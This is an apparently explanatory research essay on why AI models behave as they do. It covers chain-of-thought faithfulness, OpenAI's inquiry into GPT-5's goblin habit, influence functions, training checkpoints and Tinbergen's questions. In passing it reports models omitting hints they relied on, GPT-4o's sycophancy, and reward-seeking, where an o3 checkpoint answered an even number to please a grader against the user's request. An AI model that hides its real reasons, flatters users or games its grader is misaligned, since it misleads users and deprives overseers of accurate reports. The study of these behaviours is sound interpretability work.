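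Another of Zaman and Srivastava's arguments is weaker. They sampled many responses to each question, and for Gemma 3 4B the chance that at least one of 16 mentioned the professor was close to 90%. They take this as a sign that the model usually left the professor out only for brevity. But if each response had only a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would still be about 89%, and a user normally reads only one response. The automatic judge that looked for mentions was also poor, since only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. They repeated two of their other tests without relying on the judge, and those results held up.

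Whether the omission matters depends on the question. If someone asks why the model considered C at all, the reasoning may be a fair partial answer. But if they ask why it chose C rather than B, and it would have chosen B without the hint, an explanation that omits the hint does not answer their question.

The difficulty of the task also seems to affect how faithful a chain of thought is. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that chains of thought tend to be faithful when a model needs them to do the task, and that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) links the causal role of the reasoning to the difficulty of the task. A hint that gives away the answer makes the reasoning unnecessary, so tests that use such hints probably show chains of thought when they are close to their least faithful.

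The models Mayne and colleagues studied also had no obvious reason to misreport anything. The researchers leave open whether their result would hold for a model with an incentive to hide its reasons, and the figure of less than 2% for exploited hints is a reason to doubt that it would.

A combined experiment could test much of this. Researchers could plant a hint in the original question, remove it from the altered one, and ask a predictor to use the model's explanation of its first answer to predict its second. If the explanation left out the hint, the predictor should predict the same answer and be wrong. On this account, simulatability scores should be much lower for these pairs than for pairs that differ only in ordinary facts, at least for the same models and the same kind of explanation.

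In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) search ordinary conversations for odd behaviour, rather than planting it, and edit the prompts to find its causes. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program in which `randomNum(10, 2)` returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. It misstated the range, for example as 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 responses. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

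Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own answers. The models improved, including on kinds of prompts not used in training. Training them to write open-ended explanations gave weaker and more mixed results. That is unfortunate because users need these explanations most when they have no idea what went wrong. If they already suspect a cause, such as the names in a prompt, they can change it and run the prompt again.

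## Explanations from the history of training

When Karvonen and colleagues renamed two inputs in a program that generates random numbers, Gemma 3 27B almost stopped misstating the range of those numbers. The experiment shows that Gemma had relied on the inputs' names instead of doing the arithmetic, but it doesn't show why training produced a model that does this.

A training-history explanation accounts for a behaviour by the data, rewards and stages of training that gave rise to it. A mechanistic explanation instead describes what in the network produced the behaviour, and somebody can know either explanation without the other. The classifier that labels a cow on sand "camel" does so because the camels in its training photographs stood in deserts and the cows in meadows. Developers who know this can work out which photographs to add, even if they know nothing about how the network works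 internally.

### The goblin inquiry

*Where the goblins came from* (2026) is OpenAI's account of tracing an odd habit back through training. In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1, then the newest model in ChatGPT, was strangely overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody was very alarmed.

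The increase was much bigger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that one setting accounted for most of it. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and the one called "Nerdy" had a system prompt (instructions the developer places before the conversation) telling the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* adds that goblin mentions under Nerdy rose by 3,881% between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

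These figures don't yet show that training was involved. Prompting any model to use playful language will probably make it mention goblins more often, and OpenAI accepts that the prompt was part of the reason. It suspected training because the mentions seemed to increase from one release to the next.

So it compared outputs the model had produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score outputs containing either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

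Both outputs in each comparison were attempts at the same task, so silly tasks can't explain the difference. But the audit doesn't isolate the effect of the word "goblin". A response that contains the word is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with a duller noun and scoring the response again would have separated the word's effect from that of the other playfulness, but OpenAI reports no such test. It also doesn't give the size of the advantage or explain why some datasets showed none.

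Goblins also appeared without the Nerdy prompt, even though OpenAI had applied the reward only with it. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same relative proportion. To illustrate with invented numbers, if mentions rose from 1 in 100 responses to 10 in 100 with the prompt, they would rise from about 1 in 10,000 to 10 in 10,000 without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to the model's other responses.

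That inference is reasonable, but two curves that rise together may have a common cause. For example, another reward in the same run could have favoured whimsical metaphors everywhere. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which developers reuse a model's outputs as examples for later fine-tuning, so rewarded outputs that mention goblins in one round can become training text in the next. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. This shows that the material for such a loop was present, but not how much of the increase came from it.

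The decisive test would be to repeat the training without the reward and change nothing else. OpenAI removed the reward, but it also filtered creature words out of the training data, and it reports no results from a model trained after either change. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, which fits the theory that the habit had spread. OpenAI had to instruct it in a prompt to stop. Retiring Nerdy in March 2026 reduced mentions of goblins by GPT-5.4 Thinking, but this only removed a prompt that elicited them.

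### A reward with one part removed

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) reports a test of this kind on two small models. A "student" model writes lists of made-up words or of numbers, and a "judge" model scores them. The student never sees anything the judge writes. The judge prefers a particular animal, and this preference may come from an instruction as simple as "You love elephants". A second copy of the student trains the same way under a judge that prefers another animal, such as tigers.

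Kim and Choi measured how far the two students' preferences between the animals had diverged after 80 training steps, in 46 usable combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals. In 17 of them, at a false-discovery rate of 5%, each student leaned further towards its own judge's animal than the other student did. Often both had shifted towards the same animal, but by different amounts. The preference had reached the students only through scores for lists that never named an animal.

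Kim and Choi then split the reward into a part the two judges shared and a part on which they differed. They removed only the part that differed in two combinations, and the transfer disappeared in both.

This is good evidence that a slight slant in a reward can change outputs that the reward doesn't score, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's reward did so. The effects were also tiny. For example, a shift of 0.035 on their scale changes the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7%. In several of the successful combinations, the animals that the student named hardly changed, and in most combinations they detected no effect.

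### Why goblins, and why this goblin

Reinforcement learning can only reward words that the model already produces, so the Nerdy reward may explain why the model mentioned goblins more often, but not why it mentioned them in the first place. OpenAI admits that the pattern may have started before November. Its account also doesn't explain why a reward for nerdiness favoured creatures. The model's other tic words included "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", while most of its uses of "frog" were legitimate. I doubt that anybody could have predicted that "pigeon" would become a tic word and "frog" would not.

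The inquiry also explains why GPT-5.1 mentioned goblins more often, but not why it did so in any particular reply. Suppose it told a programmer that a "little goblin" in her code was causing the crash. After a rise of 175%, there were 275 mentions of goblins for every 100 before, and 100 of them would have been expected at the old rate. The inquiry could not show whether hers was one of the extra 175. Explaining hers would require the details of that particular run, just as explaining a chatbot's answer of 42 would.

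In an earlier investigation, OpenAI had trouble explaining even the tendency. In April 2025, an update made the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT sycophantic, or too eager to agree with its users. The programmer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's account at length in a blog post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory from past conversations, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI thought that each "may have played a part" when combined, and that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It said that memory made the problem worse in some cases, but that there was no evidence of a broad effect.

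Comparing the model before and after the update can show that the update changed its behavior, but not which part of the update was responsible. To test three changes, OpenAI would have to train and test eight versions, one for each combination. Even then, the sycophancy might not divide into separate contributions from each change. If the model became sycophantic only when two changes were combined, both would be equally responsible, like the two flags at the second lender.

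### A score for every training example

Rewards and updates are fairly few, but a language model learns from billions of sentences. Data attribution gives each training example a score for its contribution to an output. Ideally, the score would measure how the model's behaviour would differ if it had been trained without that example. Measuring this directly requires retraining the model from scratch for each example, so researchers estimate it.

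The best-known estimate is the influence function. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, write it (in slightly different notation) as

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z') = \nabla \mathcal{L}(z', w)^{\top} \, H^{-1} \, \nabla \mathcal{L}(z, w)$$

Here $z$ is a training example, $z'$ is the output to explain, paired with its input, and $w$ is the weights at the end of training. The right factor is the gradient of the loss on the training example, and the left factor is the gradient of the loss on the output. Between them is the inverse of the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Removing one example moves the weights very little in directions where the loss curves sharply, because moving them further would quickly raise the loss on the other examples.

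Dividing the result by the number of training examples gives the predicted rise in the loss on $z'$ if the developers had left $z$ out. A higher loss means that the model assigns $z'$ a lower probability, so a positive score means that $z$ made the output more likely.

For example, suppose the one-weight network $f_w(x) = wx$ is trained with the squared loss on 100 examples that all have $x = 1$ and whose right answers average 3. Training settles on $w = 3$. One of the examples, $z$, has the unusual answer 13, and the case to explain, $z'$, has $x = 1$ and the answer 4. The gradients are −20 for $z$ and −2 for $z'$, and the Hessian is 2, so the score is $(-2) \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times (-20) = 20$. Leaving out $z$ should therefore raise the loss on $z'$ by 20/100, or 0.2. Retraining on the other 99 examples lowers the weight to about 2.90 and raises the loss from 1 to 1.21, which is close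 to the estimate.

The formula works because the loss has a single lowest point, training reaches that point, and one example in 100 barely changes where it is. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) found a similarly close match for logistic regression, a simple statistical method, on pictures of handwritten digits. Deep networks break these assumptions. As Sindlinger and colleagues explain, developers rarely train them until the loss stops falling, and the loss may be flat or even curve downwards in some directions, which leaves the inverse of the Hessian undefined or misleading. The usual fixes make the formula computable but change what it estimates. The Hessian of a large model is also far too big to invert, so researchers have to approximate it.

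### Checking the scores by retraining

Since so much can go wrong, the scores need an independent check. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses a common one on GPT-2. The researchers take 100 random halves of the training data and use the influence scores to predict the loss on a given passage after training on each half. They compare these predictions with the actual losses of 100 models trained on those halves. The correlation between the two rankings measures how well the method predicts. A more direct check is to delete the highest-scoring examples, retrain, and see whether the model changes more than it does after deleting the same number at random.

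Retraining quickly comes to require too much compute for models much larger than GPT-2. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) calls retraining from scratch the ground truth but intractable in most practical settings. It mostly relies on a test that needs less compute, which measures how the top-scoring examples affect the likelihood of an output.

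Results on these checks are mixed. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports consistently poor performance in most of the settings tested. But Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, got nearly perfect predictions by differentiating through the whole training run, step by step, instead of using the Hessian at the end of training. This gives how slightly reducing the weight of any one example would change the final output. To test the predictions, they dropped a random 1% of the data and retrained. For a 2-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on instructions, the correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. For an image classifier it was 0.96, against 0.25 for earlier methods.

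These numbers are impressive, but the method has some limits. It requires a training procedure in which small changes to the data have smooth effects, and many standard procedures need adjusting first. The calculation also has to be repeated for every output, though *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) tries to reduce the computation by handling many outputs at once. Finally, dropping a random 1% of a fine-tuning set is a much smaller change than, for example, removing every text about goblins from pre-training.

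### Which model would have been different?

Ilyas and Engstrom also fix the seed of the training run, meaning that they keep the starting weights and the order of the data the same. Without this, training twice on the same data gives two different models, and no score for the data can account for the difference. Let $m$ be the behaviour of a retrained model and $\hat{m}$ the prediction. Averaged over seeds, the squared error is

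$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{m} - m)^2\big] = \big(\hat{m} - \mathbb{E}[m]\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(m - \mathbb{E}[m])^2\big]$$

A better method can reduce the first term on the right. The second term is the variation between seeds, which Ilyas and Engstrom call "unattributable" to data. If the seed is fixed, the second term is zero, and the question becomes how this particular model would have turned out with different training data.

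*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) accounts for the randomness in training and examines how an example changes the whole range of models that training might produce. In a small curve-fitting task, removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most, but removing the point next to it made the predictions vary far more from run to run. Ranking the points only by their effect on the average prediction would have made the second point seem fairly unimportant. The paper also proves that influence functions approximate the step-by-step calculation when training runs for long enough, which may be why influence functions sometimes work on networks that violate their assumptions.

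Someone who wants to know why a deployed model behaves as it does needs the scores for the fixed seed, while a developer about to train a new model on the same data needs the average across seeds or, better, the whole range. Confusing the two can be misleading, because the scores depend heavily on the order in which training examples happen to appear. *f-INE* (2025) gives a case in which one training example got a high influence score when it appeared early in training and a much lower one when it appeared late.

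### What the influential examples contain

A high score identifies an example but not what the model learned from it. To test this, Sindlinger and colleagues chose properties they could remove from the training data, such as reflexive pronouns ("The boy hurt himself"). They trained one model on the full data and another on the same data minus the sentences their filter caught. Then they picked test cases that only the full model got right, so that what it knew must have come from the missing sentences, and checked whether influence functions pointed to those sentences.

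Their main, contrastive ranking is based on an example's influence on the correct sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one ("The boy hurt herself"). In the model trained on the most text, up to 86% of the ten top-ranked examples for sentences like "There are few cars" had the right property. For reflexives, the figure was at most 30% in that model, though it was clearly higher in models trained on less text. An ordinary keyword search reached 100%.

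A top-ranked example that lacks the target property isn't always a mistake, though. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it may well help a model learn that "boy" goes with "himself". Most of these examples were related to the target property in a similar way.

Influence functions were also rather weak at finding the sources of facts. At most 35% of the top ten mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France. On Wikipedia, with one version of the method, two thirds mentioned only one of them. Some of this is a fault in the scores, which gave too much weight to very short sentences like "Buenos Aires, October 23." But it may also reflect how models learn facts. The model trained on Wikipedia knew 20.5% of the 3,221 facts for which its data had reasonable support. Training without the sentences that stated or hinted at the facts it knew lowered this by only 3.2 points.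 So for many facts there may be no short list of sentences to blame, only a lot of faint evidence spread over the whole collection. (Sindlinger and colleagues used small models and a single seed, so the exact numbers may not carry over.)

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used influence scores to try to change whether four open models of up to 7 billion parameters declined to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They selected the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples that should encourage this behaviour the most, including a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the 2.5% that should discourage it the most. Deleting these examples or counting them twice had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the answers in the same examples changed the models' behaviour strongly, and more than rewriting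 randomly chosen examples did.

Luo and colleagues conclude that influence scores do find good places to intervene. This is more useful for changing a model than for explaining one, because "the model declines to answer because of these examples" implies that it would decline less often without them. Redundancy is one possible reason for the failure. If a thousand examples train the same behavior, deleting fifty of them changes little, just as clearing one flag changed nothing at the first lender.

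*Concept Influence* (2026) defines attribution not only for a single output but for any behaviour that can be written as a smooth function of the weights, such as the total loss on a set of test examples. A developer could therefore use many prompts at once to look for the origins of a tendency, such as mentioning goblins often.

In reinforcement learning, the training examples are the model's own outputs. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) scores them with a method called TracIn, which adds up small contributions over the course of training:

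$$\text{Score}(z) = \sum_{\tau} \eta_\tau \, \nabla \mathcal{L}(z, w_\tau) \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}(V, w_\tau)$$

Here $w_\tau$ is the set of weights at step $\tau$, $\eta_\tau$ is the learning rate at that step, and $V$ is a set of test cases. If the two gradients point the same way, a training step on $z$ also lowers the loss on $V$. The sum could in principle show which rewarded outputs made "goblin" more likely. But it covers only the run that took place. Without one of those outputs, the model would have been slightly different afterwards and would have written different outputs to learn from.

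### Watching the network change

A checkpoint is a copy of a network's weights that developers save partway through training. Researchers can test a series of checkpoints to find out when a behaviour appeared, or examine their internals to see how the parts of the network that produce it formed. The second kind of work is often called developmental interpretability.

Grokking is a good example of what the history of training can explain. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) fully reverse-engineered how a small transformer does addition on a clock face and divided grokking into three phases, according to a course page from the Bau Lab, a research group. The network first memorises its examples. It then gradually builds a circuit that does the arithmetic, while its scores on new examples stay poor. Those scores rise sharply only after it gets rid of the memorised answers. The checkpoints show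 that most of the learning happened before this rise, although it looks sudden from the scores alone.

Larger models are harder to follow because a feature in one checkpoint may have no obvious counterpart in the next. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, train a crosscoder, a network that learns one shared list of features for several checkpoints. They use it to track features of grammar, such as the detection of irregular plural subjects, as these features appear, persist or vanish during pre-training. They also measure when each feature starts to affect the model's performance on a task, which needn't be when it first appears.

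Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, used checkpoints to trace reward-seeking to one stage of training. Reward-seeking is a model's tendency to do whatever it believes its grader will reward, even against the wishes of the user or developer. In one case, a late checkpoint was asked for a random odd number but answered 4 when a stray block of data in the prompt suggested that a grader rewarded even numbers.

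A model might follow a grader's preference only because it assumes that the user shares it. To rule this out, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. In one set, graders reward a certain coding style $f$ while the developer $D$ prefers the opposite style. In the other set, the preferences are the other way round. They then measured how often each copy used the style:

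$$\text{Grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

If the first copy used it in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 40 points in the grader's favour. The gap tended to grow between early and late checkpoints of a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. Similar gaps between pairs of authorities that didn't include a grader stayed small.

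This is decent evidence that reinforcement learning strengthened the tendency, since the model didn't simply become more obedient to everyone. The measurement also passed a test on a model whose history was known. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained an open model to exploit flaws in its rewards. On one coding style, the trained model's gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. But checkpoints from one run show only when something changed. Finding out which of the rewards changed it would again require training the model differently.

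### Just-so stories

Naomi Saphra thinks it is a mistake to study only the finished model. In *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, she compares this to studying biology without evolution. Europeans once believed that a bird was honoured to find a cuckoo's egg in its nest and fed the chick out of Christian hospitality. This explanation fitted what people saw, and only the cuckoo's evolutionary history made it clear that the bird had been tricked.

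Saphra calls such accounts just-so stories, after folk tales like the one about how the leopard got his spots. Researchers find a tidy pattern in a trained network and assume it serves a purpose. But the pattern might be like the human tailbone and have lost a function it served earlier in training, or it might be a side effect that never mattered.

Her best example, in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), concerns image classifiers. Some of their neurons respond strongly to only one class of picture, such as cats. The networks did better when researchers prevented such neurons from forming during training, even though these neurons seem necessary for recognising cats.

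An obvious objection to historical explanations is that a network's history affects its outputs only through its weights. Two networks with identical weights would give identical probabilities for every input, however they were trained. Whatever produced an output must therefore be present in the finished network, where researchers can find it by experiment. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a mechanistic explanation to be causal and falsifiable, and a just-so story is neither. Researchers explained the curve detectors in InceptionV1 by studying the finished network, and the explanation held up when the circuit was rebuilt by hand.

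Saphra replies that experiments on a finished network are easy to misread. If switching off a neuron ruins a model's French, the neuron may help produce French, or it may interact with so many other parts of the network that disturbing it does damage. The intervention also puts the network into a state that never occurred in training, where it may behave erratically. Checkpoints provide a separate test, because a structure responsible for an ability should arise together with it. In one type of language model, performance on some difficult grammar improved rapidly right after a certain internal structure appeared.

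I think the objection holds for single outputs, and Saphra is right about much of the rest. Even her cat neurons fit this division. Preventing them during training shows that a network can classify cats without them, but not that a network which has them makes no use of them. The neurons may still help explain why a particular network labelled a particular picture "cat". But no experiment on a trained network can settle why networks have such neurons at all, or whether the next one will.

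Saphra writes that history isn't enough for causal claims, which need interventions, and that some simple claims, such as that a neuron responds to a certain property, need no history. She advises repeating an analysis on several checkpoints, and describes a case where this helped. She and her co-authors had trained text classifiers with different seeds and found that they fell into clusters that handled new kinds of input differently. The seeds might have sent the models down different paths, or one cluster might have been a stage that slower runs hadn't left yet. Checkpoints showed that some models did move to the better cluster, but those at the centre of each cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, so differences in training speed couldn't fully explain the clusters.

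Explanations from training history can be just-so stories too. "OpenAI rewarded playfulness, so the model learned to talk about goblins" would have sounded nearly as convincing if the words had been "wizard" and "dragon". The audit of the rewards and the tracking over training support this explanation but don't prove it, because there was no comparison run without the reward.

Very few people could carry out that run. Saphra points out in the interview that companies rarely release intermediate checkpoints, even when they give some access to a model's internals, and that outsiders almost never get to compare several training runs of a large model. Outsiders can make such comparisons with small open models, some of which come with checkpoints from throughout training. For the chatbots most people use, outsiders have to rely on the developer to investigate and publish what it finds.

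## The comparison with explaining human development

Tracing a chatbot's habit back to its training resembles tracing an adult's habit back to her childhood, and many writers on AI make the comparison. Some use it to argue that researchers should study how networks learn rather than what they contain after training. Others use it to argue that AI companies don't understand their own systems, or to recommend a better way to train them. The comparison supports some of these arguments much better than others.

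### Asking how a system learns to work

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, start from artificial networks and draw a conclusion about brains. Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. The code for a network that can learn to recognise objects takes fewer than 100 lines, and students can understand it.
2. After training, the same network contains millions of weights. Researchers can read every weight and run any experiment they like, yet nobody Lillicrap and Kording know feels that they grasp how it tells a cat from a dog.
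3. Brains also learn by changing the connections between their cells.
4. So the rules by which brains develop and learn are probably far easier to understand than the brains that result.

"What does it mean to understand a neural network?" sets a demanding standard. Someone with a good enough description of a trained network should be able to write a program that works equally well, without any training. Chris Olah's team later met this standard for InceptionV1's curve detectors, which it rebuilt by hand, but nobody has written the rest of the network that way.

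Lillicrap and Kording expect the learned part to stay difficult because most of it comes from the world, which is full of details that don't follow from any general principle. For example, adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. People aren't born knowing these facts and can't work them out from a short formula.

They therefore divide the account of a brain or a network into principles and data, which they equate with nature and nurture. Papers about famous networks already do this, stating the architecture, loss function and learning procedure in a few equations and saying only where the data came from. The equations are also more useful to an engineer, who could use them to build variants. Without knowing how a trained network had learned, an engineer could use it for little beyond its original task.

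By this reasoning, neuroscientists should ask how the brain "learns to work" instead of how it works. They should map its large-scale anatomy, which genes probably specify, before mapping every connection, which experience probably shapes. They should also ask what kind of learning would produce the activity they measure.

Lillicrap and Kording doubt that a few quantities could describe the brain the way temperature and pressure describe a gas without tracking every atom. They argue that the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and quickly lose all trace of their past, whereas a brain cell may be unique and may carry effects of experiences that go back to birth. They don't claim to have proved that a short description is impossible, and they allow that brains might be easier to explain than artificial networks, for instance if brains are more modular.

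Their case that the "nature" half is short is a little shaky. Human DNA holds at most 6 billion bits, or about 750 megabytes. They estimate that a person knows roughly 30,000 categories of object and possibly megabytes about each. At one megabyte each, the total is 30 gigabytes, or 40 times the DNA limit. At one kilobyte each, it is only 30 megabytes, or 1/25 of the limit. So the comparison depends on their further point that DNA is highly redundant and that most of its roughly 20,000 genes probably have nothing to do with the brain's design.

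A more serious problem is that the principles explain only what all networks trained by the same recipe have in common, while people usually ask why a network produced one output rather than another. The recipe for a classifier that labels a cow on sand "camel" would have been the same if its training photographs had shown camels on grass, so the explanation of its mistake lies entirely in the data, which Lillicrap and Kording think nobody can communicate.

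Nobody can take in a million photographs, but a contrastive question about a network's development needs only the facts about the data that made the difference, provided that somebody can find them. Here, "the camels stood in deserts" answers the question. Even the learning rule, the short half of the explanation, isn't fully understood, since a simple rule can have effects that surprise people who know it perfectly well, as grokking did.

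### Tinbergen's four questions

Biologists have a standard way of separating developmental explanations from other kinds. In 1963 Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, set out four questions for the field. They concern a behaviour's causes, its development in the individual, its function and its evolution, and Tinbergen wanted researchers to give each equal attention and to integrate the answers (Beer, 2020, *Niko Tinbergen and questions of instinct*).

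Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019), in *Machine behaviour*, adapt the questions to machines:

| Question | For an animal | For a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | What triggers and produces the behaviour? | A driverless car overtakes because of its driving policy and what its sensors detect. |
| Development | How did this individual acquire it? | An image classifier's errors depend partly on which labelled pictures its engineers chose. |
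| Function | How does it help the animal survive and reproduce? | Rival firms copy a trading strategy that makes money. |
| Evolution | What did the animal inherit from its ancestors? | An algorithm looks for certain features because they mattered in early successful applications. |

Learning and the history of the species are compatible explanations of a bird's song, and a complete understanding of the song requires both. Much of Naomi Saphra's disagreement with people who study only finished networks disappears once the questions are separated, since she is mostly asking about development and they are asking about mechanism.

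Rahwan and colleagues describe several ways a machine can acquire a behaviour. Programmers make design choices, such as the learning rate. Engineers select training examples. The machine may also learn from its own experience, as when a trading program picks up peculiar short-term strategies from how the market reacts to its trades. Engineers can also keep changing the system after its release.

The question about function is easy to forget, but it covers facts that the other three don't. Suppose most driverless cars on the road put their own passengers' safety first. Examining one car's internal workings would show how it does this, and its training records might show how it came to do so. Neither would explain why such cars are common. The reason may be that people won't buy the other kind.

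Development and evolution are harder to separate in machines than in animals. Most animals inherit their genes once, from two parents, but a change to one driverless car can reach millions of others through a software update, and developers often train a new model on text that an older model wrote. When OpenAI found mentions of goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, those mentions were part of both the model's development and its evolution. Tinbergen's questions are still useful in such cases, but some facts about a model's past may not fit neatly under just one of them.

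### When the task determines the outcome

Evolutionary biologists often explain a feature by what the organism had to be able to do. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, argue that the same kind of explanation can make a neural network intelligible even if nobody can summarise its weights. Knowing why a system works as it does means knowing what its behaviour depends on, including the constraints that shaped it.

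Their simplest example comes from vision. In the first area of the cortex to process visual input, many cells respond to edges at particular angles. Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a single-layer network to transmit pictures accurately with as little activity as possible. Its units came to respond to similar edges, although nobody had built this in. This suggests that the brain's cells respond to edges because doing so helps to transmit the scene accurately with little activity.

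Deeper networks provide more striking evidence. Networks trained only to name the objects in photographs predicted the activity of cells in several visual areas of monkeys' brains at least as well as models fitted directly to recordings from those cells. Untrained networks, shallower networks and layers that corresponded to the wrong brain area did worse. Cao and Yamins infer that recognising objects is so hard that a brain and a network of this type have to do it in similar ways.

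They call the general idea the contravariance principle. Let $S_A$ be the set of systems that can do task $A$, and $S_B$ the set that can do task $B$. If every system that can do $A$ can also do $B$, then $A$ is the harder task and

$$S_A \subseteq S_B$$

A harder task therefore never has more solutions than an easier one. Cao and Yamins admit that this is a tautology, but they draw useful advice from it. Scientists like to begin with a simplified task, such as telling two shapes apart on a grey background. So many different networks can do this that studying one may reveal little about how a brain recognises objects.

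The camel classifier, for example, could sort cows in meadows from camels in deserts by using either the animal or the ground. If the developers add cows on sand and camels on grass, every network that uses only the ground fails. The easy task explains how the classifier could succeed without using the animal, but not why it relied on the ground rather than the animal, since either would have worked.

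In such cases, Cao and Yamins say there may be no "why" of this kind, because the outcome was an accident of history. The mention of goblins by OpenAI's models looks like one of these accidents, because a reward for playful language limits what a model can do, but many playful models never mention goblins.

The principle also implies only that a harder task leaves fewer solutions, and those solutions may still differ from each other. Even in networks small enough to list every candidate circuit, Méloux and colleagues found several that could produce the same behaviour. The evidence that brains and object-recognising networks work alike comes from recordings of monkeys' brain cells, but there is no such second system to compare when explaining a chatbot's habits. Cao and Yamins treat their approach as a heuristic that works where the task is demanding and fails elsewhere.

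### Grown, not built

Other writers use the comparison with living things as a warning. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argued in a 2025 book that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, stress that engineers grow AI systems rather than build them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the same point in an essay on interpretability that year. Engineers set the conditions for growth but don't design what grows, so they know the process that made the system without knowing its "mind".

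These writers disagree about what to do. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop development of these systems, while Amodei wants researchers to get better at looking inside them.

The facts behind the slogan are much the same as the first two steps of Lillicrap and Kording's argument, and few people dispute them. Rahwan and colleagues also say that even the scientists who create such systems find their workings hard to interpret. The reasons for asking differ, however. Knowing the recipe is enough for somebody who wants to build a better image classifier, but it does little to reassure somebody worried about a chatbot's hidden aims, because the same recipe might produce different aims from different data.

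But the slogan shows only that nobody designed the details, and people have learned a great deal about plants and animals, which nobody designed either. Kästner and Crook compare networks to organisms because they think researchers should dissect networks too. Researchers have to find out case by case whether dissection works. With circuit tracing, Anthropic's researchers could explain some outputs satisfactorily but not others, though the same grown model had produced them all.

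Minai (2025) goes further in *Bounded Alignment*, arguing that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that is fully explainable, trustworthy and in line with everyone's values is "no more realistic" than a human being with those qualities. By AGI, Minai means an autonomous agent that keeps learning and can cope with almost anything it encounters. In Minai's view, nobody can foresee every situation such an agent will meet, and its values will emerge from its experience and may change with more experience. Its senses and abilities will also be so unlike ours that it may have no terms in common with people for discussing values. Minai would settle for behaviour that almost everyone finds acceptable almost all the time, as we do with well-behaved people and trained animals.

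This resembles the argument that explainable AI holds machines to a double standard, and Hill's reply about shared background knowledge applies here too. Everyone has felt hunger, fear and curiosity, so "he was frightened" explains a good deal. Minai points out that language models have no such drives, and expects a future agent to differ from people in important ways. If so, the standard we use for explanations of people may be too lax for AI, since nobody could fill the gaps in an explanation from their own experience.

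Minai's argument also depends on continuous learning, but the weights of today's chatbots usually stay fixed between updates. Investigators can therefore study a chatbot while its weights aren't changing, whereas a living person never stops changing.

### The child machine and model raising

Alan Turing also used the comparison as advice. In his 1950 article *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he suggested building a machine like a child's mind and educating it, instead of programming an adult mind. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) summarises his reasoning that an adult's mind results from its initial state, its education and its other experience, so the programmer could supply a fairly simple initial state and leave the rest to teachers. Turing recommended this method even though he expected that a teacher might not fully understand what was going on inside the pupil. Sceptics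 now make the same point about deep learning systems.

Turing thought rewards and punishments could be only a part of teaching, and he also considered giving the machine instructions in a symbolic language. Drechsler and Plump are right that his idea of education included more than rewards and punishments, contrary to what Mossakowski and Grass (2026) claim in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*.

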